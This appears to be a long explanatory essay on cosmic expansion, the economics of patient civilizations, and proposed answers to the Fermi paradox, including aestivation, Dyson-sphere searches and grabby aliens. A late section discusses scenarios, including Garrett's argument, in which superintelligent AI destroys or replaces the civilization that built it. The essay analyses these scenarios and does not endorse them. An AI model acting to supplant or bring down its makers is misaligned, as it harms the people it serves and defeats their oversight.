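Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect much lower discount rates from an advanced civilization. People discount partly because they may not live to enjoy a later benefit, and a civilization that has nearly eliminated its risks has less reason to discount. Minds that can pause themselves may count only the time they experience, so a trillion years asleep would not count as a delay. Impatient civilizations would never start projects that take millions of years, so the ones that undertake such projects would be patient. Economists also discount goods such as money because people can invest them, but that argument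 doesn't obviously apply to well-being itself.

The risk argument is the weakest of these because, as the previous section explained, even a tiny constant risk of extinction would cancel the gain from waiting until the sky is coldest. Sandberg and colleagues add that some members of a civilization may be less patient than others. If some can use the shared resources while the others sleep, nobody has much reason to save, so waiting also requires a lasting agreement.

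### Compete or coordinate

Hanson's 1998 paper describes what might happen without such an agreement. In his model, colonists send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow there for a while and launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that each colony acts on its own, and that an unclaimed oasis goes to whoever arrives first. The last assumption is natural for space, where it is hard to enforce a property claim against someone travelling at close to the speed of light.

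Suppose each colony launches N seeds and only one in A survives the trip. The number of colonies then multiplies by

G = N / A

in each generation. If x is the distance a seed travels and T is the time between one landing and the next, the lineage advances at the speed x/T. A colony that stays longer can launch more seeds, but it falls behind others that left earlier.

If lineages at the frontier double in number every generation, G is 2. A lineage that left a little sooner, with fewer seeds, could still maintain its numbers while pulling ahead, and its descendants would become the new frontier. This can repeat whenever G is above 1. Competition stops only when G equals 1 and colonists at the frontier are spending their entire surplus on speed. At that point, an average of only one seed from each oasis survives to found another, however fast the colonies grow.

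For the same reason, colonists at the frontier would devote many of their resources to making tougher seeds, whatever else they wanted. If dust and radiation destroy seeds at a constant rate per light year, a colony might have to launch a trillion to expect one survivor. Seeds that could travel twice as far on average before being destroyed would reduce this to a million, and doubling that distance again would reduce it to a thousand.

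Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Resources that support fast growth get used up, and anyone left behind with frontier values tries to catch up instead of building a lasting civilization. But resources that are slow to exploit remain, so the first wave doesn't necessarily destroy most of the matter it passes. A slower wave of settlers with other values could use what is left. If it moved at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume that the first wave reaches. Hanson lists property rights, other forms of coordination and these slower waves as the main things his analysis leaves out.

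How much selection can do also depends on the length of each journey. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model involves short trips, and therefore many generations, which gives selection plenty of time to work. Probes launched directly to distant galaxies would go through very few generations.

Long trips also reduce the disadvantage of pursuing goals other than growth. Suppose a colony must double its industry 40 times before it can launch, which takes 40 years if it puts everything into growth. A colony that devotes most of its output to happy lives and grows at a tenth of the speed needs 400 years. The extra 360 years would be ruinous on a trip of ten light years, but on a trip of a million light years they would add less than 0.04 percent to the travel time, and the slower colony could make up the delay by flying very slightly faster. Almost any values might therefore survive competition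 over intergalactic distances, though perhaps not competition between neighbouring stars.

#### Agreements made before anyone leaves

In a 2008 essay, Hanson writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That era would probably come before the first launches. A probe travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light would reach a galaxy a million light years away only about 10,000 years after light that left at the same moment. Anyone who wanted to stop it would have to send a message or a faster probe within that time. For a star ten light years away, they would have about five weeks. Sandberg and colleagues think that decisions made before launch could still bind colonies that have lost contact, especially if those decisions are self-enforcing.

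AI may make such agreements easier to keep. Selection needs variation, and living things vary because copying introduces mistakes. Software can check its copies with a 256-bit checksum, which a random change has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing. A probe could therefore carry its founding rules across the universe without accidental changes. But a checksum doesn't stop a system from reinterpreting its rules as it learns, or protect against founders who wrote bad ones. Since nobody could renegotiate afterwards, Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving room for other theories of value, including those of any aliens the settlers meet.

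Reaching an agreement may be the hardest part. Binder thinks bans on automated industry would be very hard to sustain, because any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than the rest. If output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, and a ten-year lead means about a thousand times. One state or company might then be able to impose terms on everyone else, which would solve the coordination problem without their agreement. Binder warns that such a state would no longer depend on its own citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

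Existing space law provides little basis for an agreement about other stars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty in space and makes them responsible for what their companies do there. The space lawyer Gregory Radisic told Newsweek that the treaty was not written for millions of satellites (*FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, 2026). He argues that countries should not make decisions with global consequences through domestic licensing alone, and may need new international rules. When the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for a million satellites, it ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. At least eight other companies have similar plans, and China reportedly wants an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030. If governments can't agree on who may fill low orbit, where they can watch each other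 and retaliate, they seem unlikely to agree about other stars any time soon.

Some writers think no agreement would hold. In an article for Nautilus, Phil Torres uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that spreading through space could make human annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that his picture of conflict is largely flawed and warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent a flourishing future. But it accepts that plans for space should take the risk of vast suffering seriously. The case for settling the rules early holds even if conflict is only a modest possibility.

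### Hurry or be careful

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though every second of delay loses an enormous number of potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of all potential lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. Bostrom calculates that a total utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Ord later estimated that each year of delay loses one part in five billion, which would make the acceptable delay about 50 million years.

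The argument assumes that waiting makes the future safer, but other dangers continue in the meantime. If pandemics and wars carry a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, the expected loss from that risk is 500,000 times as large as the loss from matter moving out of reach. A delay then helps only if each year removes more risk than it adds. A careful developer may also gain nothing by waiting if a careless one continues.

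People who give special weight to those alive today have a different objection. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the population. If advanced AI could cure ageing, many people who might otherwise have lived for centuries would die during a delay. Bostrom noted in 2003 that such views make speed more important. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) returns to the question, considering only the interests of people who already exist.

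His simplest comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it. Without it, the average person might live another 40 years. If it reduced everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. The expected number of years is then higher with superintelligence as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

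This figure treats a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years as equal to a certainty of about 40, which few people would accept. If the value of a life grew only as the square root of its length, the highest acceptable risk would be 83 percent. That is still very high, but the choice between now and never is also unrealistic, because researchers can make the technology safer while everyone waits. When Bostrom includes such progress, he finds that under many assumptions it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full use. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

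The two outlooks differ on how long to wait. If the remaining risk is fairly small and success would be worth far more than life today, someone who cares only about people alive now should wait as long as each further year cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For someone who counts all future lives equally and ignores other dangers, the threshold is about 0.00000002 percentage points, nearly 40 million times lower. Both people would support a pause while safety research was advancing quickly, but once progress slowed, only the second would keep waiting.

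The interests of people alive now are a reason to develop medicine quickly, but not to rush probes to other galaxies. Once AI had made long lives possible, nobody would die because a launch was delayed by a century. A civilization could therefore use the first benefits of AI quickly and take much longer to decide about expansion. Spending a thousand years agreeing on rules for settlement would put about one in five million of the reachable galaxies out of range, provided that nobody left before the talks ended.

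## Do these limits help explain why we see no aliens?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" He meant other civilizations, which have had plenty of time to get here. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury cite an estimate that the median Earth-like planet is 6.4 billion years old, nearly two billion years older than the Earth. In two billion years, a ship moving at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way more than 200 times. Yet the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has found nobody.

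The question is harder if travel between galaxies takes little energy. If a few thousand years of sunlight could power the launch of probes to every reachable galaxy, a civilization from another galaxy could have settled ours. An answer therefore has to explain why we see no aliens from any of a great many galaxies.

Any explanation that depends on how civilizations behave must also account for exceptions. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that if 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves, the puzzle would hardly change. In *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, Dvali and Osmanov (2023) estimate that the Milky Way forms about 0.9 potentially habitable planets a year, and cite a range of one in a thousand to one in one for the share that produce a technological civilization.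 Over five billion years, that makes between 4.5 million and 4.5 billion civilizations. Even if only one in a million of them expanded, this galaxy alone would have had between four and 4,500 expanding civilizations.

### Aestivation as an answer

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed that the aliens are already here and asleep, waiting for a colder universe. Sandberg and colleagues list six assumptions:

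1. Some civilizations matured long before humanity.
2. They can spread over large regions and control what is in them.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some mature civilizations aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

They consider the first two likely, and point out that if either is false, the Fermi question has a different answer. They find the third and fourth hard to judge. A defender can stockpile far more equipment at home than an attacker can ship in, but attackers can converge on one point from a region that keeps growing. The fifth assumption depends on the gain from waiting, and without the sixth the hypothesis wouldn't answer the Fermi question.

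Exceptions weaken this explanation less than most others, because a sleeping civilization would have a reason to keep the rest quiet. It would leave machines on guard to stop anyone from using up its matter, perhaps by banning self-copying probes. One early civilization could then keep a whole region quiet, whatever the others in it wanted. In a LessWrong thread about Sandberg and colleagues' paper, a reader asked why such guards hadn't diverted a meteor towards the Earth centuries ago. Someone replied that humans would not exist to ask the question if they had.

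#### What a sleeper would have to save

The sixth assumption is easier to test than it looks, because matter goes to waste while a civilization sleeps. For example, heavy stars collapse into black holes, which locks away about 2.5 percent of the matter that goes into stars. A civilization could reduce this loss by seeding gas clouds with dust, so that they form smaller stars. According to Sandberg and colleagues, a galaxy like ours would need about 10⁻⁵ solar masses of dust a year, or three Earth masses. The only sign visible from a distance might be a shortage of hot blue stars.

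Preventing other losses would be much more conspicuous. Colliding galaxies throw gas, stars and dark matter into intergalactic space, and avoiding a collision means changing a galaxy's speed by 200 to 300 kilometres a second. A change of 300 kilometres a second would use up 0.1 percent of the galaxy's mass if the exhaust were pure light. (Sandberg and colleagues give 3.5 percent, which doesn't match their formula.) If the manoeuvre took a billion years, a galaxy of 10¹² solar masses would shine about 300 times as brightly as all the stars in the Milky Way. Pulling galaxies together before expansion separates them would be just as conspicuous.

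Astronomers have seen nothing of the kind. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that this counts against any sleeping civilization in the surveyed universe that wants to keep as much mass-energy as possible, including dark matter, or to hold it all in one connected region. The sleepers that remain possible either care only about their own galaxy or supercluster, or have spread widely and don't mind that their settlements will lose contact with one another. To find sleepers, Sandberg and colleagues recommend searching for places where something is preventing matter from escaping into the space between clusters, and for gravitationally bound structures more massive than standard cosmology predicts.

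#### What survives the rebuttal

The thermodynamic objection by Bennett and colleagues removes most of the support for the fifth assumption, because it means a civilization has no reason to let starlight escape into empty space. It also weakens the sixth assumption, since a civilization that collected the light would be visible.

Even a civilization that planned to wait should care about wasted starlight. Sandberg and colleagues treat it as a minor loss, and it is a small share of a star's mass, about 0.07 percent. But if a colder universe would allow 10⁸⁸ lives, as in the earlier example, losing that share of the energy would mean 7 × 10⁸⁴ fewer lives. One reader in the LessWrong thread made the same objection and added that the two halves of the hypothesis conflict. If the losses are too small to be worth preventing, it is hard to see why the guards would stop an impatient neighbour from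 building a Dyson sphere.

Another reader suggested a version that doesn't depend on the thermodynamics. If the first civilization to spread has goals with steeply diminishing returns, it could give up a trillionth of its territory with almost no loss, let latecomers such as humanity develop there, and step in only if they expanded too far. This is a form of the "zoo hypothesis", on which aliens are present and leave us alone. It has the advantage of requiring only one civilization to behave in a particular way, but nothing we can currently observe supports it.

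### Other answers from the physics of computing

Ćirković and Bradbury propose that advanced civilizations move to the outskirts of the Galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm their computers. They picture these civilizations as compact city-states that don't need an empire and are hard to see from far away. The most controversial of their eight assumptions, they say, is that every advanced civilization tries to process information as efficiently as possible, whatever its biology or culture.

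A civilization would gain little by moving to the Galaxy's outskirts. Far from any one star, a computer in the Galaxy's disc can already cool to about 3.5 K, so even leaving the Galaxy entirely would allow less than 30 percent more erasures per joule. The outskirts also contain less matter. Ćirković and Bradbury themselves offer migration as part of a larger answer, alongside explosions that sterilized much of the early Galaxy.

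The futurist John Smart proposed in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) that a universal process guides all sufficiently advanced civilizations into "inner space", meaning ever smaller and denser computing. In *The goodness of the universe* (2021), he still describes this as the possible fate of intelligence everywhere. Small computers have an advantage because signals cross them quickly, but they also have less surface to shed heat from. Their owners could also still use the matter they left outside.

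Of these hypotheses, Smart's depends most on having no exceptions. Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) quotes a passage in which he compares civilizations that stay in ordinary space to failures in an organism's development and expects them to be very rare. The comparison breaks down because a failed embryo dies, whereas a civilization that stayed in ordinary space could fill a galaxy with copies of itself.

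Dvali and Osmanov also make a claim about all advanced civilizations, but they predict detectable signals. They argue that black holes store quantum information more compactly than anything else can, so every long-lived civilization will eventually compute with them. Small holes release their information faster, so a civilization would do better with many small ones than a few large ones. A hole that takes about a second to process its information would have a mass of around 1,200 tonnes, and making it would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a week.

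Such a hole would radiate intensely. A civilization could block most of the radiation, but hardly any of the neutrinos. Dvali and Osmanov calculate that IceCube, a neutrino detector in Antarctica, could detect about 2,500 civilizations in the Milky Way if each used a star's entire energy output to make these holes. With more than about 42,000, IceCube would record more high-energy neutrinos than it does. Black-hole computing therefore can't explain why we see no aliens, though fewer civilizations could be doing it undetected.

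### Searching for waste heat

A civilization could be detected by the heat it has to shed. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) explains that this heat would most naturally come out in the mid-infrared, so a large civilization is detectable even if it never sends a message. The search, known as G-HAT, used data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky in infrared.

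Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, examined about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind. They found none in which a civilization could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat. This implies, with 95 percent confidence, that a civilization is doing so in fewer than one in 33,000 galaxies of the kind they examined. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in the infrared to be consistent with a civilization converting more than 50 percent of the starlight. These probably have natural explanations, because dust around newly formed stars also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared.

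The survey is much weaker evidence about civilizations that use only a small share of their galaxy's starlight. In a dusty spiral galaxy, the natural infrared glow could mask a civilization using 10 percent. Griffith and colleagues say that a few percent would stand out in a dust-free elliptical galaxy, but their colour cuts removed many ellipticals from this sample. The survey would also miss very cold computers. Heat from a shell at 300 K peaks at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, well within the range of WISE, but at 50 K the peak moves to 58 micrometres, and the telescope's longest band is at 22. However, a shell that cold would take far more building material.

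#### Project Hephaistos

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala, searched about five million stars within 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light years) for partial Dyson spheres. In 2024 it reported seven candidates, labelled A to G. All seven are small red stars with extra infrared light, as if something at 100 to 300 K surrounded them. Later work added three more, H, I and J. Dust seems an unlikely cause because dusty discs around stars this small are very rare, and these would be unusually warm and bright.

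Distant galaxies are a better explanation. Some galaxies have an actively feeding black hole surrounded by so much hot dust that they are faint in visible light but bright in the mid-infrared. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds, so a star with one of these galaxies behind it looks like a star with a warm shell. Circles five arcseconds in radius around all five million stars would cover 30 square degrees of sky, so a type of galaxy that occurs once in every four square degrees would produce about seven false candidates by chance.

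*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) confirmed one such case with networks of radio telescopes. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then checked the other nine against existing images and catalogues.

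| Candidate | Evidence | Is a background galaxy responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| G | Active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star | Yes |
| B | Radio and infrared sources together, 3 arcseconds from the star, with a faint smudge there | Very likely |
| C | Probable galaxy 3.5 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 from the infrared source | Very likely |
| A | Radio source within 2.5 arcseconds of the star, too close to separate | Probably |
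| H, J | Faint objects 3 to 5 arcseconds away | Unclear |
| D, E, F, I | No obvious contaminant | No clear sign of one |

The neighbouring objects are better evidence of contamination than the positions of the infrared light alone, because Ren and colleagues found that the longer infrared wavelengths were often as far off-centre for ordinary stars of similar brightness as for B and C. The four candidates with no obvious contaminant are not strong evidence for Dyson spheres, since the check would miss a galaxy almost exactly behind a star. Planned observations with the James Webb Space Telescope should be sharp enough to separate the two. Even if every candidate fails, the search will have ruled out only the kinds of Dyson sphere it could recognize.

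### Grabby aliens

The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors try to work out where aliens are from the fact that we see none. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides civilizations into "loud" ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control, and "quiet" ones, which don't. Their model covers a simple kind of loud civilization called "grabby". It expands in every direction at a fixed speed until it meets another, and no new civilization like ours can arise inside its territory.

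The model has three parameters:

| Parameter | What sets it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time | The number of hard steps in evolution | About the 6th power, plausibly 3rd to 12th |
| How often grabby civilizations appear | Today's date, treated as a typical starting date for one | Within a factor of about two |
| How fast they expand | Our not seeing any | More than half the speed of light |

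A hard step is a stage in evolution that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If life must pass n hard steps, its chance of finishing within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. When life does succeed, the steps are on average evenly spaced, so the gaps in Earth's history give a rough estimate of n. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain for complex life. That suggests 5.4/1.1 − 1, or about four steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value.

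If a civilization takes six hard steps to evolve, humanity is surprisingly early. A planet that stayed habitable ten times as long would have a million times the chance of producing a civilization, and small stars can shine a thousand times as long as the Sun. Most civilizations should therefore appear trillions of years from now. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that sees an empty sky must arrive before then.

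The estimate of speed depends on a selection effect, for which *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) gives a formula. Among the starting points from which light could have reached us by now, a share 1 − (v/c)³ are too far away for a civilization expanding at speed v to have arrived. At half the speed of light, the share is 88 percent, so if such civilizations were common, we would probably see some. At 99 percent of the speed of light, it is 3 percent, and nearly all the civilizations we could have seen would have settled the Earth before humans evolved. An empty sky therefore suggests that grabby civilizations are either very fast or very rare.

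With these parameters, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and our descendants would meet them in roughly 200 million to two billion years. Each civilization would end up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, while the reachable universe, counted the same way, contains about 4 × 10¹⁰. If the model is right, the earlier estimates of what one civilization could collect are more than a thousand times too high, because other civilizations will have taken the rest.

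The model is also discouraging for SETI. If grabby civilizations begin as quiet ones, Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other civilization to have ever lived in the Milky Way only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for each grabby one. For us to expect one to be active here now, the ratio must be over ten million, if quiet civilizations last a million years. Anyone who thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of spreading to the stars should therefore expect that no other civilization has ever lived in the Milky Way.

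#### Doubts about the model

Our early arrival is puzzling only if advanced life can also arise on the long-lived planets around small stars. If it can arise only on planets that stay habitable for ten billion years or less, humanity is still in about the earliest 11 percent, assuming six hard steps, but that hardly needs an explanation. Flares from small stars, or the loss of their planets' atmospheres, might restrict life in this way. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path like Earth's, and that ocean planets, for example, would avoid most of these problems.

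In *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, written before the model existed, Claudius Gros disputes one of its central assumptions. Gros argues that civilizations that start out dedicated to expansion may not stay that way, so the Galaxy could hold a stable population of them without ever filling up. The usual answer is the selection among rival settlers described earlier, but that selection works less well if one founding agreement binds them all.

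*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that industry run by AI could spread too quietly for us to see. If so, an empty-looking sky limits the number of expanding civilizations much less than Hanson and colleagues assume. They had considered a similar case, in which grabby regions differ only subtly from the rest of the sky. Astronomers might then find the regions' borders as long circular arcs, but the fact that we haven't noticed any would no longer show that aliens expand quickly.

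The model also simplifies cosmology. The power law that best fits the universe's expansion so far has distances growing as time to the 0.9 power, but Hanson and colleagues mostly use ⅔ because 0.9 gives more extreme results.

### Perhaps nobody is there

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord think there may be nothing to explain. People often multiply one best guess for each stage, from the formation of planets to the rise of technology, and get a large number of civilizations. But some of these guesses could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Their paper *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* finds that once a calculation includes the full uncertainty, there is a substantial chance that we are alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe.

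A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose the Galaxy has ten billion suitable planets, and the chance that each one produces a civilization is equally likely to be 1, 1/10, 1/100 and so on down to 10⁻³⁰. The average number of civilizations is then 360 million. But the chance that there are none is about 65 percent, because most of the possible values for the chance per planet are below one in ten billion. The large average comes almost entirely from the few highest values, and seeing no aliens is evidence against those values.

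The simplest answer is that the universe is nearly lifeless. This requires no assumptions about what aliens want, and it fits the waste-heat surveys. It conflicts with the grabby model mainly over why we appeared so early. If life can take trillions of years to develop around small stars, a nearly lifeless universe leaves our early arrival unexplained, which makes Hanson's explanation, a deadline set by expanding civilizations, more attractive. Evidence that planets around small stars cannot support complex life would remove the grabby model's advantage.

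### Could AI be what silences civilizations?

Michael Garrett, one of the astronomers who studied the Hephaistos candidates, argued in a 2024 paper that AI could end most civilizations. AI improves much faster than space travel, so a civilization is likely to face superintelligent AI while it still lives on a single planet, where one disaster can destroy it. He suggested that technological civilizations typically last less than 200 years. If they lasted 200 years, and Dvali and Osmanov's 0.9 planets a year all produced civilizations, only about 180 would exist in the Galaxy at any time. The nearest would typically be thousands of light years away, so its signals would reach us long after it had ended.

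But Garrett's argument explains missing radio signals better than it explains missing expansion. An AI that replaced its makers could itself mine planets, build probes and give off waste heat, so its takeover would only change which kind of alien we should look for. Many writers on SETI already expect most intelligence in the universe to be artificial. Ćirković and Bradbury, for example, base their whole proposal on the historian Steven Dick's idea of a "postbiological universe".

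AI could explain the silence if it brought down its makers and then failed to replace them. This could happen if, for example, AI helped people design weapons or fight a war before machines could run mines and factories on their own. That dangerous period might be short, since industry could grow very quickly once AI could staff it. An AI could also survive but not want to expand. Either outcome is plausible for one civilization. But *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) points out that short lifetimes can explain the absence of visitors only if all civilizations are short-lived. If the Galaxy has had a few million civilizations, AI would have to lead to one of these outcomes almost every time.

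The silence is therefore poor evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude that the Fermi question gives no good reason for pessimism about humanity's survival, because the obstacle may well lie in the past, at the origin of life or of intelligence. Estimates of the danger from AI have to come from studying AI itself.

### If most observers live in the far future

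Suppose that computation in a colder universe could support 10³⁰ times as many observers as the present era. What we can infer from living so early depends on which of two disputed rules of reasoning we use. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were random draws from all the observers who ever actually exist. If the vast future happens, the chance of living this early is then about 10⁻³⁰, so our early position is strong evidence that it never happens. Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were drawn from all possible observers, which makes worlds with more observers more probable to begin with. A world with 10³⁰ times as many observers starts out 10³⁰ times as probable, but an observer in it is 10³⁰ times less likely to live as early as we do, so the two effects cancel. This rule therefore doesn't favour aestivation, although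 Sandberg and colleagues say it does because sleeping civilizations leave more resources for later observers. It does favour worlds with more observers in our own situation, so Hanson and colleagues note that it raises the expected number of quiet civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues add that either rule may make it more likely that we are a historical simulation, run in the cold era by someone with computation to spare. If so, the empty sky would be evidence only of what the simulation's makers chose to include.
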